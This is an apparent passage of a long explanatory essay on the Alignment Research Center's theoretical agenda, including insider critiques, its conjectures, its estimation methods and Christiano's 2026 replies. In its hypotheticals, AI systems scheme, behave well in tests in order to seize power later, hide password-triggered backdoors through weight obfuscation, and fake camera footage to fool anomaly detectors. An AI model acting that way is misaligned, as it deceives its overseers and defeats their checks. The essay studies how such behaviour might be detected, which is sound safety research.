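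Neither commenter could say how often elegant theories succeed, because nobody has counted the failures. The objection about testing is stronger. It applies even to theorists who state their conjectures precisely, because a valid proof can still be about the wrong thing. Turing's definition proved to be about the right thing when engineers built computers and found that it described what the machines could do. Altair's theory couldn't be tested this way until powerful agents exist, and by then it might be too late to correct it. The objection applies less to ARC, which can compare its estimates with the behaviour of existing networks.

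### The verdict of a former insider

Matolcsi worked at ARC as a theorist from October 2023 to January 2025. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he gives the ambitious version of ARC's plan roughly a 0% chance of success. His colleagues usually said 10–20%, and Christiano's current estimate is about 10%.

Matolcsi knows that zero sounds overconfident and gives two reasons for choosing it. The first is the plan's ambition. The second is that, with so much at stake, even a small chance of success would have obliged him to keep working at ARC. The second reason concerns his own decision and is not evidence about the plan, so his figure is best read as "too unlikely to spend my career on".

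His main objection is that ARC needs to build several enormous things and does not know what any of them would look like. He suspects that parts of the plan may be impossible, but does not claim to have shown this. He used to compare the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one group laying bricks in Liverpool by studying tiny networks and another laying the road in New York by discussing how to use explanations that nobody yet knew how to write. His detailed objections concern the facts that models learn from data and the uses ARC had in mind for its explanations.

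But Matolcsi sees a decent chance that the attempt will produce some useful empirical technique, something like the sparse autoencoder, a tool from interpretability research that splits a network's internal activity into more readable pieces. If that is all ARC achieves, he thinks people should judge it as they would any other interpretability group, and not mark it down for having aimed higher. He still would not choose a plan for its by-products when the plan itself is very unlikely to work, and he believes that ARC's researchers would leave too if they shared his pessimism.

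His testimony carries weight because he knew the plan from the inside, and ARC itself recommends his articles to readers who want to understand the objections. But he says he never fully understood the thinking of Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the most complete picture of the agenda, so the plan he rejected may have been better than the one he describes. It is also a bad sign for the plan that a researcher who worked on it full-time for over a year and volunteered to explain it to the public never felt able to do so.

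His verdict is also about ARC as it was in early 2025. After returning to ARC, Christiano replied that it now had much clearer and bolder answers to most of Matolcsi's questions. He conceded that the answers made the agenda look more ambitious, but thought they moved the difficulty to the early steps and made the later ones more plausible. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond, so we don't know whether the new answers would have changed his estimate.

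He had already said that he would be "extremely impressed and surprised", and would have some hope for realistic networks, if ARC found one method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, such as picking out the second-largest number in a list. Success on a single task would persuade him much less. ARC could attempt this on small networks now, without waiting for the rest of its plan.

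### Where sceptics and defenders part

They disagree on five questions:

1. Do the formal statements describe trained neural networks? Vaintrob suspects that ARC chose its mathematics before looking closely enough at what networks do.
2. Do proved results help with frontier models? Matolcsi doubts that ARC's explanations would work for the uses it had in mind.
3. Can enough people pose and solve the problems? Aschenbrenner wanted to draw on the far larger number of people who can run machine learning experiments.
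4. How long do open conjectures take, and how much do AI systems that prove theorems change that? Christiano's case for a backup plan depends on its being ready in time.
5. Do the results accumulate? If they do, ARC's work could be worth having even if Matolcsi is right about its plan.

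## Whether the formal statements describe trained neural networks

Vaintrob suspected that ARC had chosen its mathematics before looking closely enough at what networks do. ARC has put its beliefs into two main statements. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is fully stated in mathematics, but it concerns untrained circuits. The matching sampling principle covers neural networks, including trained ones, but it relies on a word that ARC has not managed to define. Neither statement accounts for the real-world data that frontier models learn from, and this was Matolcsi's biggest fear about ARC's search for explanations.

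### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are built from gates that each act on a few bits. A circuit C on 3n bits has the property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. ARC treats this property as a coincidence. Whenever P(C) is true, the checking algorithm, or verifier, V must accept some fairly short advice string π, but for 99% of random reversible circuits it must accept none.

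The earlier chance estimate for n = 10 has a general form. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each of these inputs would avoid an output ending in n zeros with a probability of 1 − 2^−n, nearly independently of the others. The probability that they all do is therefore

(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) = [(1 − 2^−n)^(2^n)]^(2^n) ≈ (1/e)^(2^n) = e^(−2^n),

because (1 − 1/k)^k approaches 1/e as k grows. For n = 10 this is e^−1024, or about 10^−445.

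Even that does not rule out luck, because there are so many circuits. For a random circuit, ARC suggests n² layers of n gates, picking each gate from the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. With n = 10 there are 1,000 gates and more than 10^4,600 ways to pick them, so plenty of circuits would have the property by chance. As n grows, the probability falls much faster than the number of circuits rises. At n = 20 the probability is about 10^−455,000, but there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits. Hilton says ARC chose the property so that nobody should expect any circuit to have it by luck. A large circuit with the property, such as the one that flips every bit, presumably has it because of some structure. The conjecture is about these large circuits, so small ones don't test it.

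ARC worked on triangles in random graphs before it wrote any of its drafts about circuits. Each graph has three groups of n points, and each pair of points from different groups is joined with a probability of about 1/√n. With 10,000 points in each group and a probability of 1/100, we would expect about a million triangles, give or take 2,000. ARC counted a graph as an outrageous coincidence if it had more than roughly n^1.75 triangles, which is ten million here. It then asked whether a verifier with only enough time to read through the edges, and a similar amount of advice, could tell such graphs from random ones. The time limit is needed because a slower verifier could count the triangles.

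Such a verifier exists, but for an uninteresting reason. The number of triangles equals the trace of a product of three tables of edges, and a surplus that large forces an unusual pattern in at least one table. The advice string can describe the pattern with a few lists of numbers, which the verifier checks. Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to permanents, which are much harder to compute. ARC concluded that these settings were not rich enough to test its principle and moved on to circuits.

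The next two drafts were about circuits, and both were abandoned. The second made sampling infeasible, since a random function outputs n zeros on only about one in 2^n inputs, and for n = 100 a verifier would need about 10^30 tries to expect a single case. The remaining problem was that many random circuits ignore their input. Switching to reversible circuits solved this, because a reversible circuit must give different outputs for different inputs.

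### What a verifier could get away with

These repairs removed the easy shortcuts, but a verifier could still meet both conditions without finding anything people would call an explanation. The 99% figure allows this, and ARC cannot simply raise it to 100%, because a verifier that was right about every circuit would imply that NP = coNP, which is doubtful. Any ordinary circuit that answers yes or no to an n-bit input x can be turned into a reversible circuit that takes x and 2n other bits, leaves them all unchanged if the answer for x is yes, and flips the last n bits if it is no. If the last n bits start as zeros, they end as zeros exactly when the answer is yes, so the new circuit has property P exactly when the old one never answers yes. The verifier could therefore check short proofs that an ordinary circuit never answers yes, which is enough to prove the equality.

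Under the 99% requirement, V only has to detect that a circuit is unusual in a way that might give it the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the rest. Only 2^n settings of the scrambled bits matter, so the chance that the circuit has property P is about (1 − 2^−n)^(2^n), or 37%. V has no obvious quick way to tell which of these circuits have the property. Since it must accept all that do, it will probably accept the other 63% as well. An accepted advice string is therefore evidence that P(C) may be true, which is weaker than a proof.

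V might even ignore the zeros. For example, it could treat π as a compressed description of the circuit, and accept if π unpacks into the right circuit within the time limit and is at least ten bits shorter than the standard description. There are too few short strings for more than about 0.2% of circuits to pass, so this verifier meets the second condition. If every circuit with property P could pass, the conjecture would be true, but acceptance would show only that a circuit is unusual. ARC points out that anything with a strange property has a shorter description than usual if there is no limit on the time taken to unpack it. It is much harder to determine whether there is always a short description that unpacks fast enough. If there is, the conjecture is true for the kind of unsatisfying reason that Neyman thought possible.

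Even a more satisfying proof would not apply directly to a trained network. A trained network is surprising because it makes far smaller errors on its training data than a random one would. This is a matter of degree, whereas P(C) is either true or false. The conjecture also guarantees only that a suitable π exists, while a company would have to find it. Nobody trained the circuits, so nothing in the conjecture corresponds to training data. ARC connects circuits to networks through its more general belief in the no-coincidence principle. A proof of the conjecture would support this belief but would not imply anything about a particular network.

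The general belief has at least one awkward case in mathematics, the Hadamard conjecture. The conjecture is that for every multiple of four, there is a square table of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Matolcsi says mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find any simple argument for it. This more or less committed ARC to thinking that the conjecture is either false or true for a simple reason that everyone has missed. One missing argument is weak evidence against the general belief, since people may find it later, but it supports Matolcsi's point that the belief is an uncomfortable thing for an alignment plan to depend on.

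### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is closer to what an AI company would need, because it goes from a network's weights to an estimate of its behaviour. Write M for the network's architecture, θ for its weights and M_θ(x) for the number it outputs on input x. For the AI engineering assistant, M_θ would be the assistant and the catastrophe detector together, and its average output would be the probability of catastrophe. In ARC's first version, every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has an advice string π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ. For every tolerance ε, G must then meet three conditions:

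1. It takes no longer than the time needed for about 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
3. It is mechanistic.

Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives the same expected squared error. If ε is 0.01, for example, G has to be as accurate as the average of 10,000 random runs, in about the time those runs would take.

ARC illustrates how this might be possible with a circuit that has 100 input bits. A simple heuristic argument gives an estimate that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the gap. If the gap arises because several gates reuse the same inputs, the advice string can include this fact, and G can correct its estimate without running the circuit. Or it may be that only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a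 1. Then the advice only has to identify the ten bits, and G can try all the combinations. The advice describes the structure, and G computes whatever is due to chance.

But the project was started because sampling misses rare catastrophes, and an estimator that only matches sampling may miss them too. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the variance of the output is p(1 − p). An estimator that outputs zero has a squared error of p², which the second condition allows whenever p is below roughly ε². With a budget of 10,000 runs, G could therefore output a risk of zero for any catastrophe rarer than one in 10,000.

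ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit. This may well be true, but it isn't part of the principle, so proving the principle would not show that anyone can estimate a one-in-a-billion risk. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano makes a bolder conjecture, closer to the use ARC has in mind, that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method for all problems.

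The first version also had a simpler flaw. The advice string could contain the network's average output, and G could copy it. ARC fixed this by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x. G now has to estimate the average of M_θ(c, x) over x for a randomly chosen c, and the second condition applies to its average error over all contexts. If a context is 100 bits long, there are about 10^30 possible contexts, far too many for the advice to list every answer, so it has to contain information that helps G estimate the average for whichever context is chosen.

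ARC is willing to defend this version, but a guarantee about the average allows large errors on a few contexts, and people who worry about catastrophe care about a few questions much more than the rest. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the context contains a certain password. G could be badly wrong about those contexts and still have a tiny average error. Christiano now says that a very specific question, one that takes n bits to specify, may need another n bits of advice. Those extra bits might be few compared with the rest of the advice, which is as long as the network itself, but somebody would still have to find them.

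The "train and explain" version is meant to find the advice. It treats training as an algorithm T that turns random bits into weights. For every T there has to be an explaining algorithm E that uses the same random bits, takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time, and produces the advice. G's error now has to match that of sampling on average over training runs as well as contexts. If E took as long as T, it would double the total running time, which ARC would consider a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

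This version comes closest to describing a real model, though it guarantees only that some E exists for each T. A company would also need a proof that shows how to construct E. ARC's researchers think that E must track the training as it happens. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. ARC says that if a network's weights were scrambled like this, standard analysis of the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. Matolcsi considered a case where ARC perfects its method but a company is still building on a base model it trained years before. He thought ARC would agree that this could be fatal to its plans unless the company was willing to train a new model from scratch.

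Unlike the verifier in the no-coincidence conjecture, the estimator G has to accept its advice from the explaining algorithm E without checking it. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high purely by luck. E can record this as it happens, but has no short way to prove it to G. If G had to check the claim, ARC would allow it more time by a factor equal to the number of weights, around a trillion for the largest models, and ARC does not expect this to be feasible. Accepting the advice unchecked is reasonable as long as ARC controls E, but the accuracy of the estimate then depends on E having worked properly throughout training.

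### The missing definition

The matching sampling principle depends almost entirely on its third condition, that G be mechanistic. Without it, G could just run the network on random inputs, and the principle would be trivially true. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", only the loose idea of deducing an estimate from the weights.

In a strange-looking example from ARC, a network takes 20 bits as input, and a crude heuristic argument puts its average output at 0. The network is then run on 100 inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, because the runs only show the outputs for those 100 inputs, and there is no structural reason to expect the same output on the others. If the network always outputs 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, but the estimator should not give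 1 until it has that explanation.

In 2025 ARC's rule of thumb was that a mechanistic method avoids random sampling, though ARC warned that this was not entirely correct. By 2026 ARC described the idea as a ban on assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. A mechanistic method may therefore examine randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from them. The ban also applies to the network's parts. If two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, the method may not assume that they are correlated in general. ARC wants a rule this strict because a deceptive model could behave well on every input anyone has tried.

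ARC has also tried to describe the properties of a good estimator without defining how it must work. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) argues that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If G(Y | π) is its estimate of a quantity Y given an argument π, its estimate of Y − G(Y | π) from the same argument should be zero. If that second estimate were 5, the first should have been 5 higher. This is a sensible requirement for any estimator, but it doesn't distinguish deduction from sampling.

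The matching sampling principle is not yet a conjecture in the strict sense, as ARC acknowledges. Its researchers say they have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work. This is probably true when they are trying to confirm it. If they build an estimator for one kind of network, as they have for simple random ones, other people can inspect it and will usually agree about whether it is mechanistic. Refuting the principle is harder, because someone would have to show that no mechanistic estimator works for some kind of network, which requires knowing everything that counts as one. ARC is therefore more likely to abandon the principle because its researchers have run out of ideas than because someone has found a counterexample.

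People can already disagree about whether a particular account of a network is mechanistic. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, someone announced a complete account of one of ARC's AlgZoo models, which are small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. This model has 432 weights and finds the second-largest number in a list. The commenter reported an accuracy of 95.3019%, read from the weights, that matched the sampled figure to every digit. Sampled figures contain random error, so a separate calculation would normally differ in the last digits. The match suggests that the commenter's method had analysed the errors on the same sample of inputs. ARC would presumably not call that method mechanistic, but a definition of the term would settle the question.

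Other parts of ARC's plan are further from being formalized. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reason, for example because the model has tampered with a camera. According to ARC, nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture. ARC also needs a mathematical function that scores how good an output is, but has recently spent very little time on what that function should be. Even a perfect estimator would only measure how often a model fails by whatever standard people had supplied.

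### Facts that come from outside the network

ARC's statements assume a specified distribution of inputs. The matching sampling principle uses random strings of bits, and ARC's work on random networks uses inputs drawn from a normal distribution, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of requests people send to a chatbot.

ARC suggests learning about the inputs by sampling while still analysing the model mechanistically. In its simplest example, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread but an unknown average. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the true average is 0, and the model fails on any input above 5. Only about 3 inputs in ten million cause a failure, so someone who tried 10,000 inputs would almost certainly see none. But they could use those inputs to estimate the average to within about 0.01, which is enough to calculate the failure rate to within roughly 5%. This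 is far more accurate than counting failures, but all of the improvement comes from knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve. If the real distribution has a different shape far from the average, the calculation could be badly wrong, and 10,000 inputs might not reveal the error.

ARC treats the world and the model differently on the grounds that training has optimised the model to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the world in this way. This argument is convincing for ordinary requests, such as homework help. It is less convincing for requests written to get around a model's safeguards, because people have optimised those requests to cause failures. ARC acknowledges a related exception for people who plant misleading training data. It has spent very little time on real data so far, although it thinks the problem has recently become a series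 of bounded technical questions.

Matolcsi thought the difficulty also affected what ARC was trying to explain. While he worked there, ARC often set its hardest questions aside until it had solved the problem of empirical regularities. ARC hoped to explain everything a network does, but it would have to accept some things as brute facts, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". Matolcsi worried that if ARC could accept any pattern in the training data as a brute fact, it could also accept that the model behaves nicely whenever a tester asks it to, and so learn nothing about whether the model was only pretending.

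ARC's answer at the time was to avoid drawing a line. An algorithm would build the explanation piece by piece, with a compute budget set as a percentage of the compute used to train the model, and a scoring rule would reward it for explaining the most important things first. Matolcsi called the problem of using this budget well "capacity allocation" and thought nobody knew how to solve it. He imagined a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A good explanation would normally mention gravity. But if the scoring rule rewarded this, the algorithm might spend its whole budget working out Newtonian physics, which the model never learned, before it explained anything related to deception. The rule would somehow have to discourage this while still rewarding the algorithm for discovering that a model behaves well in tests in order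 to gain power.

A commenter replied that ordinary training faces a similar problem. A network has to memorise some facts and derive others from general principles, and training achieves this without anyone specifying which are which. If the search for explanations ran parallel to training, it might divide the facts in the same way. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training only has to produce a model that performs well, and a scheming model can do that. The search for explanations must also reliably expose the scheming, even though doing so would not improve the model's performance or simplify the account of it.

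ARC also considered starting from the catastrophe detector and working backwards to the parts of the model that affected the detector's output. This would let the algorithm identify what mattered, but Matolcsi said ARC had no actual plan for doing it. Another proposal was to have a second network generate the requests from random numbers, so that the distribution of inputs would be a mathematical object. But the second network would need to be trained on real data, so ARC would then have to explain that network's brute facts instead.

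Models that use tools or work with people create a further problem. If a model solves problems by running code or searching the internet, an explanation of its success has to include facts about the code interpreter and the internet. Explanations that involve people usually mention their goals. For example, we expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. But if an AI is guarding a diamond, and we explain the diamond's appearance on camera by saying that a competent AI wants it to appear there, the explanation is equally true whether the AI protected the diamond or faked the picture. Matolcsi never found out how much of this kind of explanation ARC would allow.

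### Christiano's reply in 2026

Christiano, once again ARC's executive director, answered these objections in 2026. He agreed that the plan Matolcsi had described was worrying. At the time of that plan, ARC had expected to treat some logical facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns, as empirical regularities. If ARC could accept such a fact without explanation, it was hard to see why ARC should not also accept without explanation that the model tells the truth.

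ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system. Suppose a chess program is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen. Christiano thinks ARC should be able to deduce this figure from the rules and the two programs, more accurately than it could by playing out games with the same effort. Empirical regularities arise only when the data come from an unknown source. Explaining purely computational systems is therefore a clean subproblem, and ARC could not attribute a failure there to brute facts about the world.

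Christiano also thinks ARC no longer needs capacity allocation for this part of the work. In 2025 ARC imagined an estimator G(X | π) that used an argument π to estimate a particular quantity X. It now imagines a family of estimators G_m(X | π), where m is the computing budget. For a random network, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion weights, a single π of about the same length should help with any typical question about the network. ARC would build π during training to capture all the structure the network had learned. It would leave the endless unstructured details out of π, and the estimator would account for more of them as m increased.

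This is a good answer to the problem of where to draw the line in a computational system. It also makes the plan easier to test, since ARC can no longer decide after a failure that the behaviour didn't need explaining. But it solves the problem by assuming that π exists and that ARC can find it during training, as the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle states. It also commits ARC to explaining all of a network's learned structure, when Matolcsi already doubted that ARC could explain the important parts.

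Christiano is more tentative about real data. ARC would train a separate model of the environment and then, taking that model's facts as given, deduce how the AI behaves. He accepts that ARC would again face a capacity problem in deciding which facts the model should learn. He proposes that it learn whatever is needed to predict how well the AI performs during training, which should include anything the AI could have learned about the environment. This approach would handle the example of the apples and the Moon, because the model of the environment could learn both facts without connecting them.

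Christiano relies on a preference for simple facts to stop good behaviour from counting as a brute fact. A network can store the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" in a tiny share of its weights. But "This model always behaves nicely when we ask it to" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learning system biased towards simple facts would have to derive the behaviour from the model's internal workings rather than adopt it as a fact about the world. This is plausible for a model that does a lot of internal planning, which Christiano considers a precondition for misalignment. Patterns of intermediate complexity, such as how people react to flattery, will be harder, because it may be unclear how much of the pattern belongs to the world and how much to the model.

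The model of the environment would also be a product of machine learning. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano acknowledges that ARC will have to care about how this model generalises to new situations. ARC set out to answer the same kind of question about the AI. The question may be easier to answer for a model that only predicts data and has no reason to deceive anyone, but Christiano has not shown that it is. He also concedes that ARC's plan does not guarantee that AI systems built by other AI systems will be aligned.

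Christiano does not think the postponement is a trick. He expects to be able to test the approach to real data fairly quickly once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings, and he thinks that if ARC fails, it will probably fail there first. But ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks, and Christiano says explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. If ARC never gets that far, nobody will find out whether his answer about real data was right.

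## Whether proved results help with frontier models

A proof would help an AI company only if it came with a method, the method worked on a trained model, and the company needed the answer. In ARC's example of three independent one-in-a-million conditions, knowing the structure reduced the work from about 10^18 runs to three million. At a million runs a second, that cuts the time from about 32,000 years to three seconds.

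This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If the same unusual kind of request triggers all three, the probability of catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the product of the three probabilities. Measuring each condition separately gives the same three figures either way, so an estimator has to determine from the network itself whether the conditions are linked.

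### Random networks

ARC's most developed method is cumulant propagation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies it to multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to it. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a bell curve and measure departures from it.

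The method starts with inputs whose distribution is known. Suppose a neuron computes 0.6a + 0.8b from two independent inputs, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The sum also has an average of 0, and its variance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The neuron then replaces negative values with zero, which makes its average output 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. This calculation doesn't require running the network, whereas an average of 10,000 random runs would typically be wrong by about 0.006.

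The next layer is harder because half of the first layer's outputs are zero, so they no longer follow a bell curve. But each neuron in the second layer adds up many of these outputs, and the sum of many weakly related quantities roughly follows a bell curve. The method uses the bell curve as a first approximation and corrects it with higher-order cumulants. It calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before until it reaches the output, dropping the terms that contribute least for the computation they need.

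Greater accuracy requires more cumulants. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 entries in its second-order table, about 17 million in its third-order table and 4.3 billion in its fourth. Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store the larger tables, which makes the method faster by a factor of about the network's width. They proved that for random networks of fixed depth and width n, the method can reach a small squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε², so the method's advantage grows with width.

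In experiments at width 256, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions began to do worse than sampling. The first networks in ARC's estimation contest also have eight hidden layers of width 256. Wu and colleagues expect their method to outperform sampling again on wider networks, but they don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep or narrow ones. They measured efficiency by counting arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the method is often slower than sampling because ARC hasn't seriously tried to optimise it for real hardware, according to its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026).

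The results for rare events are the most relevant to catastrophe. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a four-layer network so that it output 1 only when a value exceeded 3. Their method, using as much computation as 5,695 random runs, estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. It outperformed every other method they tested until the probabilities fell to nearly one in 57 million. Sampling with the same amount of computation is worse than guessing zero for anything rarer than about one in 5,695. This result goes well beyond the matching sampling principle, but it applies to untrained networks.

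ARC has also solved some simpler problems of the same kind. One is to find what share of all directions lies inside several random halfspaces at once, where a halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary. This share is also the probability that every neuron in a one-layer random network is active. If the boundaries are perpendicular, each one halves the share, so 20 of them leave about one direction in a million. Random boundaries are not exactly perpendicular, and the small deviations change the answer. ARC's method adds one halfspace at a time and replaces the result with a simpler polynomial after each step to keep the calculation manageable.

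*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to counting the solutions of random logic puzzles and estimating the permanents of random tables. These problems have no learned weights, so the estimator needs no advice string. ARC compares the work to the first step of a proof by induction, because every network starts out random and a method for trained networks has to handle random ones first. ARC expects the step from random to trained networks to be much harder.

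### Trained networks

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants contain most of the information, but training can change this. Suppose two quantities are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a third is always their product. Each has an average of zero and no two are correlated, so a method that stops at second-order cumulants would treat all three as independent and estimate a one in eight chance that they all equal 1. The true chance is one in four. A trained network could contain many such relationships among much larger groups of neurons, and one of them could determine whether a catastrophe happens.

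ARC's first serious attempt at trained networks concerned networks with a very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. ARC calls this "a fairly narrow setting". Its method first approximates the network with a polynomial, whose coefficients go into the advice string. ARC believes it can learn these coefficients during training. The method then has to sum an infinite series built from the coefficients. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC reported that it could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for other cases.

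The trained networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* all have fewer than 1,500 weights. Of three that ARC studied closely, it fully understands the smallest but not the largest. These results fall far short of a general method, because ARC would also have to produce explanations of networks automatically.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates for training. They trained a network eight neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide, adjusting its weights to reduce the estimated error instead of the error on sampled inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer apply once the weights stop being random.

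ARC's newest result, published on 4 December 2026, makes it very likely that one of ARC's own conjectures is false. ARC had hoped that some mechanistic estimator would always do slightly better than sampling. Sampling has a squared error proportional to 1/N after N runs, so the sum of its squared errors over all N grows without limit. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the sum of its squared errors finite. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a central version of the conjecture. They verified the counterexample in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

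ARC considers this counterexample only slightly bad news for the matching sampling principle and for its agenda as a whole. It did find estimators with the extra speed for several problems. One works for any chain of linear operations, whatever the weights, but real networks also need non-linear steps. The counterexample means a theorem about all computations probably cannot give ARC an advantage over sampling, so ARC has to rely on the extra structure of trained networks.

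ARC has experimented on language models, but not with its newer methods. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate the probability that small models, with one to four layers, would produce specific, very unlikely outputs. One approach was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the output more likely and then adjusts the estimate to account for the search. The other, closer to ARC's plan, fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated it to the rare output. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton reported that the extrapolation methods beat simple sampling. But importance sampling, which relies on running the model, did better still.

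Empirical methods are improving too. In May 2026, Aranguri and Pernice of Goodfire published *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (a rollout is one run of the model). An AI company would compare ARC's estimator with methods like this one, so the estimator would have to do more than match simple sampling on trained networks to be worth using.

### What ARC still has to build

According to ARC's 2026 account of its plan, ARC still needs estimators for many more kinds of network, and a way to find structure during training and turn it into advice. It also still has to handle real data and choose a function to score outputs.

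ARC's best guess is that the advice should be some kind of compressed description of the network. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, shows why this is difficult. In principle, the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine every weight in the network, but using this short description would require repeating the whole training run. ARC therefore imagines a series of descriptions, each longer than the one before but faster to unpack. Another idea is to divide the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part that existing methods could handle.

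One ARC researcher considers the choice of scoring function the most neglected part of the agenda. One idea is for an AI to follow the user's current preferences and leave hard questions to the user's future judgement. The AI would have to change the world in ways the user would later judge to be improvements, without manipulating the user into approving. The researcher suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could be used to train a model to do this, but doesn't expect to be able to test it for years.

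ARC plans to watch training because someone might be able to scramble a finished network's weights. Cryptographers call this kind of scrambling indistinguishability obfuscation. If two equally long programs always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from. Under the right conditions, scrambling can also hide a secret trigger, such as a password that nobody else can find. To anyone without the password, a scrambled program that misbehaves only when given it would look the same as a scrambled program that always behaves well.

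No efficient method could then reliably find the trigger in the finished network. Someone who had recorded the whole training run might still find it, because the trigger would have to enter the weights at some point.

This argument shows that no method can work on every possible set of finished weights, but not that ordinary training scrambles them, so interpretability researchers may still learn a lot from finished models. The worst case matters to ARC because it wants a method that works even if a model is trying to hide something. The drawback is that a company would have to run ARC's software as part of its training process before it had seen the software work on a model of that size.

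### Matolcsi's objections to the two uses

Matolcsi doubted that ARC's explanations would be useful even if ARC found them. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he considers an AI that guards a diamond. If the cameras have always shown the diamond because it was there, a detector that looks for unusual explanations should raise an alarm when the AI steals the diamond and fakes the picture.

But suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond is still safe, but for a reason unlike any in the training data. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any rule would flag the faked picture as an anomaly but not the robot battle. He expected false alarms even when a robber used an unfamiliar drill, though his colleagues thought only something stranger would cause them.

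A broader definition of "the usual reason" creates the opposite problem, because an attack might then not count as an anomaly. A power-seeking AI may behave well during training to gain power later, and then attack for the same reason.

ARC's proposed solution relies on faked evidence being fragile. If someone deletes half of an honest guard's actions, the diamond may vanish, but every camera will show that it has gone, whereas the same deletion for an AI that is faking the pictures may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. Matolcsi thought this was clever, but pointed out that a robber might attack the cameras as well. Deleting half of the honest guard's actions would then leave some cameras undefended, and their conflicting pictures would make the guard look guilty. He reports that ARC accepted this weakness and had no solution.

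ARC also studied an easier version, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer. A faster, untrusted model learns to give the same answers, and an anomaly is any case where the two would disagree. The detector has to predict these cases without running the slow model. This makes clear what counts as an anomaly, but Matolcsi did not think it made detection much easier. In chess, for example, a fast neural network may often choose the same move as a program that searches every possible continuation, but Matolcsi could not imagine how anyone would match the network's internal activity to steps in the search.

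Hilton, replying to Matolcsi in the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, named false alarms as one of the objections that worried him most. ARC has since set aside most of its work on anomaly detection. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still expects explanations to help developers reward good outcomes for the right reasons, but he thinks the main difficulty will probably be finding explanations at all. Working on finding explanations first is sensible, but it leaves Matolcsi's objection unanswered.

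The other intended use is to estimate the probability of rare catastrophes. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* describes a hypothetical model that misbehaves when a request is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once. If each quality appears in two of 10,000 requests, multiplying the three probabilities gives about 8 in a trillion. But untrue requests may tend to be unkind, and that correlation would be a fact about the world, so nobody could find it by studying the model. ARC answered that its estimates only need to reflect such correlations as well as the model does. Matolcsi thought this reasonable for catching a model that plans to do harm, but of little use for predicting accidents, because the model probably can't estimate how often they will happen.

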